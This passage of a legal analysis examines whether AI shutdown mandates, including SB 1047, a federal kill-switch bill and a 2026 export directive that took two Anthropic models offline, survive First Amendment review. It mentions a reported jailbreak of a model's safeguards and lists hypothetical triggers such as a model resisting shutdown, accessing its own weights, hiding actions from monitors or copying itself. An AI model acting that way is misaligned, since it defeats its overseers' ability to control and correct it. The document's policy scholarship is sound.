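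Their argument does not transfer well to a hosted model. A law against releasing secure software keeps particular code from the public, while SB 1047's requirement to keep a shutdown capability would have let a developer release any code. The developer might have had to write some code for the switch, though, and could call that compelled speech. Apple made such an argument in 2016, when the FBI sought a court order requiring it to write software that would help unlock an iPhone after the San Bernardino shooting. No court settled the question in that dispute. According to *Code Speak* (2018), the FBI paid someone almost $1 million to break into the phone and withdrew its request. SB 1047 would have been easier to defend because developers could build the shutdown capability into the hardware that ran a model, as the June committee analysis explained, and cutting power to processors expresses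 nothing.

### Published weights

Cardozo and Crocker's argument is much stronger when a law affects what a developer may publish. A developer cannot shut down other people's copies of an open-weight model, and anyone who has the weights can remove shutdown software that came with them. If a law required developers to be able to shut down every copy, they could comply only by never publishing the weights. Such a law would be like letting newspapers print only if they could retrieve every copy they had sold.

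The first drafts of SB 1047 came close to this. The bill's definition of a full shutdown changed several times in 2024:

| Text | Copies that a full shutdown had to stop | Effect on published weights |
|---|---|---|
| April 16 | All copies and derivatives in the custody, control or possession of "a person" | Read literally, included copies on strangers' computers |
| June 5 | Those held by the original developer or a cluster operator, with an exception for some licences | Probably exempted most downloaded copies |
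| June 18 committee amendments | "A covered model", and derivatives "controlled by a developer" | Probably exempted downloaded copies, as derivatives outside the developer's control |
| Final bill, August | Models and derivatives "controlled by a developer" | Exempted copies that no developer controlled |

The California Legislature may not have meant the April wording literally, since "a person" could have referred to the developer alone. That draft also did not require a switch if the developer could reasonably rule out dangerous capabilities in its model. The effective ban on publishing would therefore have covered only very large models that their developers could not show to be safe.

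The June 5 text specified whose copies counted, but its exception was unclear. It excluded models that people accessed under a licence that the developer did not grant at its discretion or negotiate separately. This describes a typical open-source licence, which offers everyone the same terms. It might also describe the standard terms that users of a hosted chatbot accept, in which case the exception could have exempted much of what the rule otherwise covered. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, called the exclusions unnecessarily difficult to interpret.

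The committee that rewrote the definition two weeks later wanted to reassure open-source developers, and promised in its analysis that the models they downloaded would not contain "an immutable kill switch". But its amendments attached the words "controlled by a developer" only to derivatives, so a critic could still ask whether the definition covered original models that a developer did not control. The final bill applied the limit to both. A company that downloaded published weights and trained them further, enough to create a new covered model, would have become a developer itself and would have needed a switch for its own version.

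The duty on cloud companies would have filled part of the remaining gap, because it could cover downloaded models running on large rented clusters, though not copies on privately owned machines.

Under the final definition, the shutdown requirement was no longer an obstacle to publishing weights, but section 22603(c) still was. It would have barred developers from making a model available to the public, including by publishing its weights, if the risk of critical harm was unreasonable. Developers would also have had to take reasonable care to put safeguards in place against harm from derivatives, a duty the bill did not limit to derivatives they controlled. Before publishing, a developer would have had to consider what strangers might do with its model after removing the safeguards. Open-source developers' serious constitutional challenge to SB 1047 would therefore have concerned the release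 ban.

If a future law required a switch for every copy, a developer could quote Hughes's instruction in Near to judge a law by its "operation and effect". The law would operate as a ban on publication, even if it mentioned only shutdown. The government could respond, as Rozenshtein argues, that weights mostly instruct machines and are not generally protected speech. It could also say that a developer cannot undo publication, so a later penalty would come too late to prevent the harm. That is a good reason to act early, but a mistaken ban would keep the weights from every researcher who wanted to study them.

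EFF lists four conditions that courts often apply to prior restraints, and one is that the restraint must actually prevent the harm. A ban could meet that condition for a model with unreleased weights, though it would be harder to justify if an equally dangerous model were already in circulation. It could do nothing about weights already released.

Limiting the duty to hosted models avoids most of these difficulties but gives up some safety. The law then covers only the copies that developers can already stop. An opponent could argue that a law that leaves out the copies nobody can stop does not serve its stated purpose. The government could answer that a legislature may address a problem one part at a time, and that stopping the developer's own copies is worthwhile if the weights have never left its computers.

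### A definition that changes every year

The AI Kill Switch Act, a U.S. House of Representatives bill, also applies mainly to hosted models. It covers only companies that offer a system through a hosted service or something similar, so a company that only published weights would seem to be exempt. A cloud company that earned enough revenue from hosting the same weights could be covered, and the duty would then rest on a business able to carry it out.

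The text is less clear about a company that both hosts a model and publishes its weights. Such a company would have to be able to "stop inference" of its covered technology, and unlike SB 1047, the bill does not limit this requirement to copies under the company's control. Read literally, the requirement could include copies that strangers run. A court would probably reject a reading that made compliance impossible, but Congress could remove the doubt by using SB 1047's wording.

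The larger uncertainty comes from the Secretary's yearly update of the bill's definitions. The Secretary must consider, among other factors, how a system's weights "are made available". This could lead the Secretary to exempt open-weight models or to bring their publishers under the law. The bill's exemption for non-commercial use would not protect many of those publishers, because they also let businesses use their weights. An agency rule could therefore impose a duty that effectively banned publication, without a vote in Congress on that question.

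Other bills gave agencies less room. Under SB 1047, a state agency would have reset the computing thresholds but could not have changed the definition of a full shutdown. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* described a 2025 federal bill that would let the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition of the systems it covered, which would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution.

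The hosted-model limit could also affect which models customers choose. TechRepublic's *Congress Moves on AI Kill Switch After OpenAI Security Incident* pointed out that businesses relying on hosted models would face the added risk that a federal order could cut off their access. A business running published weights on its own computers would not face that risk, so the bill might make open-weight models more attractive. If that happened, the Secretary would have a stronger reason to extend the rule to them.

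Developers who publish weights would have difficulty challenging this power in advance. In the CALEA case, the D.C. Circuit declined to rule on an extension that the commission had not made. That court would also review emergency orders under the bill. A developer would have a much better case once the Secretary issued a rule covering published weights, because the developer would then have to stop publishing or break the law.

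## Orders to shut a model down

The federal government has already forced AI models offline once, under an export law. On June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick barring it from giving two of its models to foreign nationals without a licence, wherever they lived and even if they worked for the company. Anthropic had released both models three days earlier. Claude Mythos 5, which finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, was available only to selected organisations for defensive work. Claude Fable 5, the same underlying model with safeguards that block dangerous requests, was open to the public. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

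### A licence requirement with the effect of a ban

In the letter, which Bloomberg obtained and News Times (2026) quoted, Lutnick wrote that "until further notice" Anthropic had to apply for an individual licence before exporting the models, and he threatened criminal and civil penalties if it failed to comply. He did not tell the company to switch anything off. The requirement included "deemed exports". The export rules treat releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as exporting it to that person's home country.

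The Commerce Department uses this kind of notice, which lawyers call an "is informed" letter, to tell one company privately that it now needs a licence for something it could previously export without one. The requirement applies immediately, without the public consultation that normally precedes a new regulation. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), the department had sent such letters fairly regularly about sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. It had never used one to bar foreigners everywhere from a product.

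The directive was formally a licensing rule, and Anthropic could have asked for permission one customer at a time. But that was hardly practical for a service that, by the company's account, reached hundreds of millions of people.

The legal basis was also doubtful, because both provisions Lutnick cited require an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely was not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* suggests a possible reply, that foreign laboratories can copy a model's abilities by training their own models on its answers, but still finds the legal backing "novel and uncertain".

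### Two accounts of the danger

Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence agencies in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises a fuller account from David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a "jailbreak", a way of getting past Fable 5's safeguards. The partner was reportedly Amazon. Sacks described the jailbreak as making a cyber weapon operable. The administration then asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused.

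Anthropic gave a much more limited account, in which Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. When Anthropic repeated the exercise, it found less capable models could identify the same flaws. All eight other models it tested could write the same demonstration, including its own small model Claude Haiku 4.5 and two OpenAI models.

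Anthropic had an interest in this result and ran the tests after the government had acted, but the government published no competing evidence. If Anthropic is right, the order would have been hard to justify as a restraint on speech, because anyone looking for this help could already have got it from a rival's model.

### How the models came back

The government lifted the licence requirement in stages. On June 26 Lutnick dropped it for supplying Mythos 5 to organisations named in an annex, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* reported that he reserved the right to change the requirements again "should circumstances change". A third letter on June 30 ended the requirement for both models, and the public could use Fable 5 again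 the next day.

Meanwhile, Anthropic had worked with the government on a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests to Fable 5. It blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding. Anthropic also promised government testers earlier access to future models. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Lutnick as writing that officials had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5".

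That remark would help someone arguing that the directive was a prior restraint. The government withheld permission, Anthropic changed what its model would answer, and the government then gave permission. A judge would probably notice that sequence, even though no published letter made the classifier a condition and Anthropic may have wanted it anyway.

OpenAI limited a release in the same period without receiving such a letter. Officials asked it to offer GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners at first, and it agreed (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). OpenAI had just seen Anthropic lose its two best models and might not have felt free to refuse. Under Vullo, though, a request made out of sincere concern about cyberattacks would not violate the First Amendment.

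### Legion LegalTech v. United States

One of Anthropic's customers sued over the directive, though Anthropic itself did not. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company, builds drafting and case-management tools for lawyers on top of Anthropic's models. Some of its developers are Canadians who work from Canada. On June 23, Legion asked a federal court in Washington to set the directive aside, calling the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" because it could never regain the ground it lost to competitors, as The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reported.

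Legion mainly argued that the government had exceeded its powers. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) lists claims under the export control statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (the main law behind economic sanctions) and the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how agencies make decisions. It lists no First Amendment claim. The Administrative Procedure Act claim faced an obstacle because Congress has exempted decisions under the export control statute from that act's rules on judicial review.

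The case involved free speech indirectly. Legion argued that Fable 5 and its outputs were "informational materials", which Congress has exempted from the sanctions law. Harvard Law Review describes that exemption as protecting free access to information, a First Amendment value. Lutnick had relied on the export control statute instead, but Congress also barred officials from using that statute against items the sanctions law exempts, subject to limited exceptions. The argument could therefore have mattered, but only if a judge accepted that a hosted model counts as informational material.

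No judge ruled on any of this. Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, published by Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion. Diana Shutzer, one of its lawyers, said the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process".

A future plaintiff in this position might not have to drop its case. Courts sometimes decide a dispute that has ended if it was too short to litigate and is likely to recur. The Supreme Court did so in Nebraska Press Association v. Stuart (1976), when it struck down an order restricting news reports about a murder case even though the order had expired. An 18-day shutdown seems short enough, and Lutnick had expressly kept open the possibility of new restrictions.

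### Near and Alexander applied to the directive

The directive fits most of Alexander's definition of a prior restraint as an order forbidding communications in advance. An official issued it, it applied to future use of the models, and Anthropic faced penalties for disobeying. No court had found that the company had done anything wrong. Ferris Alexander could have returned to selling films the next day, but Anthropic could not let any foreign customer use Fable 5 until the government agreed. It is uncertain whether the directive forbade "communications", because a court would first have to accept that using a model involves protected speech.

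In Near, Hughes judged Minnesota's law by its operation and effect, and the effect here was a worldwide shutdown. The government could answer that it had restricted only foreigners, and that Americans lost access because Anthropic's systems could not distinguish them from foreigners. That is a reasonable point about Anthropic's engineering, but officials must have known the letter's effect by that evening, and they left it in force for more than two weeks.

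A more capable switch may sometimes threaten speech less than a cruder one. If Anthropic had been able to suspend particular groups of users reliably, as the AI Kill Switch Act would require, millions of Americans might have kept their access.

Foreign nationals living in the United States on work or student visas would probably have had the strongest claim, because the directive named them directly and the First Amendment protects noncitizens in the country. Foreigners abroad would have had a much weaker claim, because the Supreme Court held in 2020, in a case about foreign aid groups, that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. American users could have relied on their right to receive information, as the addressees did in Lamont, but they would have had to show that the government, not Anthropic, had cut off their access.

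A court might instead have treated the directive as a licensing scheme. Rozenshtein called the letter "standardless", and Lutnick gave no criteria for granting a licence. The Ninth Circuit had objected to similar features of the encryption export rules in its withdrawn Bernstein opinion. But the government has won at least one comparable dispute. In Defense Distributed v. United States, the State Department treated a company's plan to post files for 3D-printed guns online as an export that needed approval. The company called the requirement a prior restraint. According to Midpage, a legal research service, the judge found that the balance of harms and the public interest favoured the government. In August 2026, Blackman and Flores (2026) asked the Supreme Court to settle when the First Amendment covers computer code, in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, filed in a related case about 3D-printed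 gun files.

Anthropic could also have argued that the security concern was a pretext. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities, and Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, publicly celebrated the order. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Sacks had accused the company of being "woke" and "leftist". In the separate lawsuit over the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic, *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (Northern District of California, 2026), Judge Lin called the government's record for its actions "slim".

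The evidence of pretext is weaker for the export directive than for the blacklisting. Amazon's report gave officials a reason unrelated to Anthropic's opinions, and they lifted the controls once the company dealt with the reported technique. Officials who wanted to silence Anthropic would presumably have kept the controls in place longer.

On the day of the directive, Anthropic wrote that officials should be able to block unsafe releases through "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Days earlier, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a similar power, with protection against political favouritism.

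### Shutdown by court order

Courts can also order a model shut down, normally after hearing both sides. The June 2024 draft of SB 1047 would have let a court order a full shutdown or the deletion of a model's weights, but only "in response to harm or an imminent risk or threat to public safety", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024).

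The final bill removed a limit, even though it looks milder because it mentioned only injunctions and other appropriate relief. It required harm or an imminent threat for most penalties, but did not expressly require either for an injunction. A judge could therefore have ordered a shutdown over a violation that had harmed nobody, although judges usually want evidence of serious harm before granting any injunction.

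An injunction that restricts speech is the classic prior restraint, as in *Near*, but courts have made an exception for some injunctions that follow unlawful conduct. The leading case is *Madsen v. Women's Health Center, Inc.* (1994), in which the US Supreme Court reviewed an order against anti-abortion protesters in Melbourne, Florida. In September 1992, a judge had ordered them to stop blocking a clinic's entrance. When they continued, the judge banned them from demonstrating within 36 feet of the clinic and added several other restrictions.

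The protesters called the new order a prior restraint. The Court disagreed in a footnote because the protesters could still express their message outside the zone, and because the judge had issued the order in response to their earlier unlawful conduct, not what they said.

The US Supreme Court nevertheless reviewed the order more strictly than it would have reviewed a general law with the same effect. An injunction applies to particular people, so a judge can more easily use it to single out unpopular speakers than a legislature can with a general law. An injunction may therefore burden no more speech than necessary to serve a significant government interest. Under that standard, the Court upheld the limits on noise and the buffer zone around the clinic's entrances and driveway. It struck down a ban on signs that patients could see from inside, because the clinic could "pull its curtains".

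California's highest court applied the same approach to software. In 1999 a Norwegian programmer, Jon Johansen, released DeCSS, the DVD-unlocking program also at issue in Corley. He had worked out the protection system by reverse-engineering licensed software, which the licence forbade. Andrew Bunner posted the program on his website, and the industry association that licensed the protection system sued him for misusing its trade secrets. A trial judge ordered him not to post the program while the case continued. The state's Court of Appeal lifted the order as a prior restraint on "pure speech".

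In *DVD Copy Control v. Bunner* (2003), the California Supreme Court reversed that decision. It agreed that computer code can be protected speech, but it considered the order content-neutral because the trial judge issued it to protect the association's property and did not object to Bunner's subject or opinions. According to Mondaq, the court held that the order was not a prior restraint because it was content-neutral and based on earlier unlawful conduct. The court reached the same result under California's own speech clause.

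The state's high court had assumed that the trial judge's findings were correct. In a concurring opinion in *DVD Copy Control Ass'n, Inc. v. Bunner* (2003), Justice Carlos Moreno stressed that appeals judges had to check those findings for themselves. When the case returned to the California Court of Appeal, the judges lifted the order again in *DVD Copy Control Ass'n Inc. v. Bunner*. They found too little evidence that the protection system was still a secret, because so many people had already posted the program.

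These cases would help a state that wanted to stop a model for reasons other than its answers. Suppose a developer released a covered model without doing the legally required safety tests, and a judge ordered it to withdraw the model until it had done them. This seems a strong case for the Madsen exception because the judge would be responding to the missing tests.

The developer could point out that the protesters in Madsen only had to cross the road, while its model could not lawfully run anywhere. Bunner weakens this objection, because the order in that case barred the defendant from posting his program anywhere. But that program was small, and the court did not regard it as a matter of public concern. A court might be more reluctant to stop a model that millions of people use to discuss subjects from tax to religion.

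Past wrongdoing does not always justify a shutdown order. In Near v. Minnesota, the judge had found a violation of state law, but the violation consisted of publishing. If a state shut down a model because its output had defamed people, the state would be using past speech as a reason to prevent future speech, just as Minnesota did. An order issued after someone stole a model's weights, or after an agent broke into a hospital's computers, would be easier to defend.

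An order would also need limits on what it covered. In *Schenck v. Pro-Choice Network of Western New York* (1997), the US Supreme Court upheld fixed zones around clinics but rejected "floating" zones that moved with people entering and leaving. An injunction against one version of a model is rather like a fixed zone, but one that also covered every future version from the developer, including versions that corrected the fault, would probably burden more speech than necessary.

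### Deleting the weights

Under Alexander, an order to delete a model may be less likely to count as a prior restraint than an order to shut it down, even though deletion seems harsher because nobody can reverse it. Ferris Alexander could still sell other books and films after the government destroyed his stock, and a developer that deleted its weights could likewise train another model. A developer under a shutdown order would keep its weights but risk contempt if it ran them.

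An order can violate the First Amendment without being a prior restraint, and deletion would face other objections, so a court would not necessarily let a state destroy a model more readily than pause it. Alexander lost his stock only after a criminal trial, whereas SB 1047 was a civil law with a lower standard of proof, and a developer might have broken it through carelessness. Four justices also thought it unconstitutional to destroy films and books that nobody had found obscene, and most of what a deleted model could have written would be lawful.

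Under Madsen, a state that ordered a developer to delete a model's weights would have to explain why a shutdown was not enough. It might have a good reason if thieves had repeatedly tried to steal the weights, or if the model had copied itself to other computers and the developer could not contain it. If the model was already switched off on a secure server, deletion would add little protection and could destroy evidence that investigators needed. The AI Kill Switch Act takes the opposite approach from California's June draft and would require a company to preserve the weights after an emergency order.

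American authorities have made companies delete AI systems before. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, a photo app, to delete facial recognition models it had built from users' pictures. The company settled, so no court considered whether the First Amendment allowed the requirement. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement of authors' copyright claims required it to delete data but not to "break the models", as one lawyer put it in Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Reaches $1.5 Billion Author Copyright Settlement*.

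### An emergency order under the AI Kill Switch Act

The federal bill would replace improvised measures like the June directive with a set procedure. The Secretary of Homeland Security would first consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, then determine whether a "covered incident" had occurred, such as a loss of control over a model. If one had, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order the company to take action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, from suspending one account to shutting down the whole system. The bill does not require a hearing or a judge's approval before the order.

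The company would have to act as soon as practicable, tell its users about the order where it could, and confirm that it had complied. The Secretary would then verify compliance, inspecting the company's premises if necessary, and report to Congress.

If the order arrived at noon on a Monday, the company would have 48 hours, until noon on Wednesday, to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the model would stay off in the meantime. If the company asked at the deadline, the Secretary would have until the following Monday to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company would also have 60 days from receiving the order to ask the D.C. Circuit to review it.

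A company that kept the model running throughout that week could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day, or $140 million in total. For a company just over the bill's $500 million revenue threshold, that would be about 28 percent of a year's revenue from the system. The Secretary could impose the penalty only after notice and a hearing, but could also refer the matter to the Attorney General. The Attorney General could then ask a district court for an injunction, and a company that defied it would be in contempt.

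The U.S. House bill does not expressly require a developer to wait for the Secretary's answer before going to court. A developer could therefore immediately ask the D.C. Circuit to suspend the order during the case. The rule that a petition leaves the order in force applies to petitions to the Secretary and does not address the court's power to suspend the order.

The D.C. Circuit has generally refused to hear a challenge from a party that is still asking the agency to reconsider the same decision. A developer that petitioned the Secretary on Tuesday might be unable to get a ruling from the court until the following week. A company with a strong constitutional argument might therefore do better to skip reconsideration.

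The deemed refusal partly protects the company, because an agency could otherwise block a court challenge by never answering. The bill has larger gaps later in the process. It sets no deadline for the court's ruling, no expiry date for an order, and no test for when a company may switch its model back on. It also gives users no right to petition, so a customer like Legion would receive a notice, where practicable, but would have to find another legal route.

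An emergency order would also fit the Madsen exception less well than an injunction, because the Secretary must find that an incident occurred but not that the company broke any law. A model might escape control despite its developer's efforts to prevent it. The government could still argue that it was responding to a past event and not to the model's output, which matches half of the reasoning in Madsen.

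### The safeguards a court would expect

If a court treated emergency orders as content-based restraints on speech, the AI Kill Switch Act would probably need substantial changes. Under Freedman, the government has to go to court itself or let the speech proceed, and a judge must rule promptly. The Act has the same three features that made Maryland's film law fail: the law left the cinema owner to start the case, kept the film off the screen in the meantime, and gave no assurance of a quick decision.

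The government would reply that it cannot leave a model running while lawyers prepare for court if the model is attacking a power grid. That argument is persuasive for the first hours or days, but it doesn't justify keeping the order in force indefinitely without a judge's approval. Courts already handle emergencies by issuing short orders and holding a full hearing soon afterwards. A restraining order that a federal judge issues without hearing the other side normally expires within 14 days unless the judge extends it, whereas Lutnick's directive lasted 18 days without any judge reviewing it.

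Even a short order may require notice if there is time to give it. In Carroll v. Princess Anne (1968), the Supreme Court set aside a ten-day ban on rallies by a white supremacist group because officials had obtained it without trying to notify the group. Notice also gave WeChat users time to win an injunction, because President Trump announced the ban on the app more than six weeks before it was due to start. Anthropic's customers had no chance to win one before the shutdown.

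The government would need to do less if a court considered the orders content-neutral. In Thomas v. Chicago Park District (2002), the Supreme Court held that a city could require permits for large events in its parks without the procedural safeguards required by Freedman, as long as officials had adequate standards and applicants could go to court. The bill comes closer to meeting that test because it defines the incidents that justify an order, requires a proportionate response and provides for judicial review. The June directive would have had difficulty meeting even this test, since Lutnick's letter gave Anthropic no criteria to satisfy.

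Congress could reduce the constitutional risk without giving up the emergency power or delaying the initial shutdown. An order might expire after a week unless a judge extended it, and to get an extension the government would have to prove both the incident and the need for a complete shutdown. Congress could also require the Secretary to explain why a narrower step, such as disabling the model's internet access, would not work.

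Later bills would extend the government's power. According to Transformer's "The strongest AI bills yet" (December 2026), the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act would all let the government block dangerous models, and the MONITOR Act would also require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. That requirement would raise the licensing problem for every new advanced model, even if nothing had gone wrong.

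## What triggers a shutdown, and which level of court review follows

In Arcara, the Supreme Court could disregard the books because prostitution had triggered the bookstore's closure. Whether a government can make the same argument for shutting down an AI model depends on what the model did. If the model broke into a hospital's computers, officials can shut it down without considering what it writes. But if they shut it down because of an answer it gave, they are responding to words, and Arcara no longer applies.

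### Sorting the triggers

The U.S. House bill lets the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown only after a "covered incident", which it defines in four parts. California's SB 1047 let developers write their own shutdown conditions. It also defined "artificial intelligence safety incidents" that developers had to report to the Attorney General, and a developer could easily have copied its shutdown conditions from that list. SB 1047's ban on offering dangerous models depended on a separate definition of critical harm.

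| Trigger | Where it appears | Conduct or words |
|---|---|---|
| The model interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down | Federal bill | Conduct |
| The model gains unauthorised access to its own weights | Federal bill | Conduct |
| Someone steals the weights, or they escape | SB 1047's reporting list | Conduct |
| The model hides a capability, intention or action from a monitor | Federal bill | Either |
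| Unintended conduct kills at least 10 people or costs at least $100 million | Federal bill | Either |
| The model disobeys its developer or operator in a "high-stakes context" | Federal bill | Either |
| The model gives "precise instructions" for a cyberattack that causes mass casualties or $500 million of damage | SB 1047's release ban | Words |
| The company or the Secretary flags a risky "use pattern" | Federal bill's list of actions | Depends on the pattern |

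When a model resists a shutdown instruction or accesses its own weights without permission, its conduct is the closest AI equivalent of the prostitution in Arcara. That conduct conveys no idea, and officials would object to it whatever subject the model had been working on. The model may act by producing text that other software executes, but a command to a machine is hard to describe as communication.

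The trigger based on deaths and costs is less straightforward. Suppose a hosted model wrongly tells thousands of people that their bank is about to fail, and the withdrawals cost the bank $100 million. The bill refers to "conduct" of the technology, which presumably includes answering questions, but all the harm came from what people read. If an agent had caused the same loss by switching off a power station, nobody would need to examine what it said to establish how it caused the loss.

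A model can also use words to hide something from a monitor, by giving a false answer. The government has a stronger case here, because false statements to a safety inspector resemble fraud, which the First Amendment does not protect.

The bill's one real protection against censorship is that both the trigger for deaths and costs and the definition of a loss of control require something the developer or operator did not intend. A developer whose model faithfully repeats the company's political views has not lost control of it. In the bank example, the developer could hardly call the false rumour its own message while also saying it never meant the model to spread it. The model's users might still have a claim, because a shutdown would also deprive them of all its other answers.

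This protection is weaker if the developer and the operator want different things. The bill does not define "operator", which could include a business or agency that uses someone else's model. If a developer has trained its model to refuse certain military tasks, and a defence agency tells the model to do one, the refusal is "contrary to the instruction" of the operator in a high-stakes setting. The natural reading is that a loss of control requires a goal that neither the developer nor the operator intended, so a refusal the developer trained into the model would not count. Congress has good reason to make that explicit, because a developer's own speech claim is strongest for refusals.

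The flagged "use pattern" could cause the most trouble. After an incident, the Secretary could order a company to suspend a pattern of use flagged as risky, and the risk may be no more than a breach of the company's terms of service. Private companies can forbid lawful speech in those terms, such as sexual fiction or election campaigning. If a company banned campaigning and the Secretary ordered it to cut off everyone who asked for campaign material, the government would be enforcing a rule it could not have made itself. The requirement that an order be proportionate to the incident should prevent the crudest abuses. A pattern defined by technical behaviour, such as thousands of automated login attempts an hour, would raise far less difficulty.

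### When the conduct consists of words

The leading case on laws that regulate conduct but apply to words concerns a federal law that makes it a crime to give "material support" to a foreign terrorist organisation. Such support includes training and expert advice as well as money and explosives. Two American citizens and six organisations wanted to teach members of the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK) how to settle disputes peacefully under international law and how to petition the United Nations, and they sued before anyone had prosecuted them.

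In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the government argued that the law regulated conduct, so the O'Brien test should apply. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed. Chief Justice John Roberts accepted that the law might generally be aimed at conduct, but wrote that for these plaintiffs "the conduct triggering coverage under the statute consists of communicating a message". Whether they could lawfully speak to the PKK depended on what they said, because teaching a "specific skill" was a crime and passing on general knowledge was not. Roberts compared the case to *Cohen v. California* (1971), in which the state had convicted a man for the offensive words on his jacket under an ordinary law against disturbing the peace.

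The plaintiffs still lost, by six votes to three. The Court applied a more demanding test than O'Brien's and found that the law passed it. It reasoned that even peaceful training could free up the group's resources for violence or make the group look more legitimate, and it gave weight to officials' factual judgments about national security. Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, thought the government had not shown that banning this kind of teaching would help prevent terrorism.

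SB 1047's definition of critical harm has a similar structure. It covered damage from a model "conducting, or providing precise instructions for conducting" a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. A state that relied on the first half would be responding to conduct. To apply the second half, a court would have to read the model's answer and decide how precise it was, which is close to asking whether the people teaching the PKK had passed on a specific skill.

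In SB 1047, the California Legislature excluded harm caused by information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. This exception makes the law narrower, because a model could repeat anything in a public library, but it also makes the law depend even more on content, because someone has to compare the model's answer with what is already public. Other covered models did not count as public sources, so Anthropic's June 2026 argument that rival models could do what Fable 5 had done would have helped it under SB 1047 only if at least one of those models was too small to be covered.

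California could have replied that the First Amendment does not protect speech integral to a crime. That argument would probably work against a person who gives attack instructions to someone he knows is planning an attack. It is harder to apply to a developer that knows nothing about the user or the conversation.

A more recent case, Chiles v. Salazar, makes it riskier for a government to rely on the word "conduct". Colorado had barred licensed counsellors from trying to change a child's sexual orientation or gender identity. The state insisted that its law regulated only "conduct", "treatment" or a "therapeutic modality", according to Religion Clause's *Supreme Court Strikes Down Most Applications of Conversion Therapy Ban* (2026). It also described the effect on speech as incidental, according to Haynes Boone's *Supreme Court Holds Strict Scrutiny Applies to Colorado Conversion Therapy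 Law* (2026). In March 2026, the Supreme Court rejected the conduct argument by eight votes to one in the case of a counsellor who only talks to her clients. It held that strict scrutiny applied and, as SCOTUSblog reported, sent the case back to the lower courts to apply it. By the same reasoning, a state could not turn a chatbot's answers into conduct by calling them the "operation" of a model.

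Colorado's law also allowed counsellors to express one view on a disputed question but not the other, a defect that an AI safety law could avoid. According to CAFE, Justice Elena Kagan suggested in a concurrence that strict scrutiny might not apply to a law that restricts speech based on its content but not its viewpoint. A ban on precise attack instructions doesn't restrict any viewpoint, so California might have persuaded a court to use a milder test.

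### Four levels of review

Depending on the trigger, a court could treat a shutdown law in one of four ways:

- It could follow Arcara and find that the First Amendment does not apply. The government would then need only a conceivable rational reason for the law.
- It could apply the O'Brien test, or the nearly identical intermediate test for content-neutral rules.
- It could apply strict scrutiny because the law depends on content.
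- It could find a prior restraint and presume the measure unconstitutional.

The choice between the first two is unsettled. In *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a law that made it illegal to distribute, maintain or update TikTok in the United States unless the app's Chinese owner sold it. The law regulated ownership, which is not speech, but more than 170 million Americans used the app to make and watch videos. TikTok's best argument came from *Arcara*, which allows closer review of a law that falls disproportionately on people engaged in expression. The Court said it had never set out "a clear framework" for deciding when such laws need closer review, and it did not provide one. It assumed that the First Amendment applied and used intermediate scrutiny. Justice Sonia Sotomayor would have held that the First Amendment did apply.

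A shutdown-capability duty raises the same unanswered question, because it regulates equipment but falls mainly on companies whose products generate text. A lower court's easiest course would be to follow the Supreme Court, assume that the First Amendment applies, and ask whether the duty survives intermediate scrutiny.

The Court called the TikTok law content-neutral because TikTok could not escape it by changing what appeared on the app. The same reasoning gives a quick way to sort AI shutdown triggers by whether they depend on content. A developer could not escape a duty based on computing cost by training its model to give blander answers, but it could comply with a ban on precise attack instructions that way, which suggests that the ban depends on content.

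An official might order a shutdown for two reasons, one based on conduct and the other on content. The government defended the TikTok law as a way to stop China from collecting Americans' data and from secretly manipulating what they saw. The Court did not decide which test applies when a law has both kinds of reason. It upheld the law because Congress would have passed it over data collection alone. If the Secretary of Homeland Security cited both a loss of control and a model's political answers, a court could likewise ask whether the Secretary would have issued the same order over the loss of control alone.

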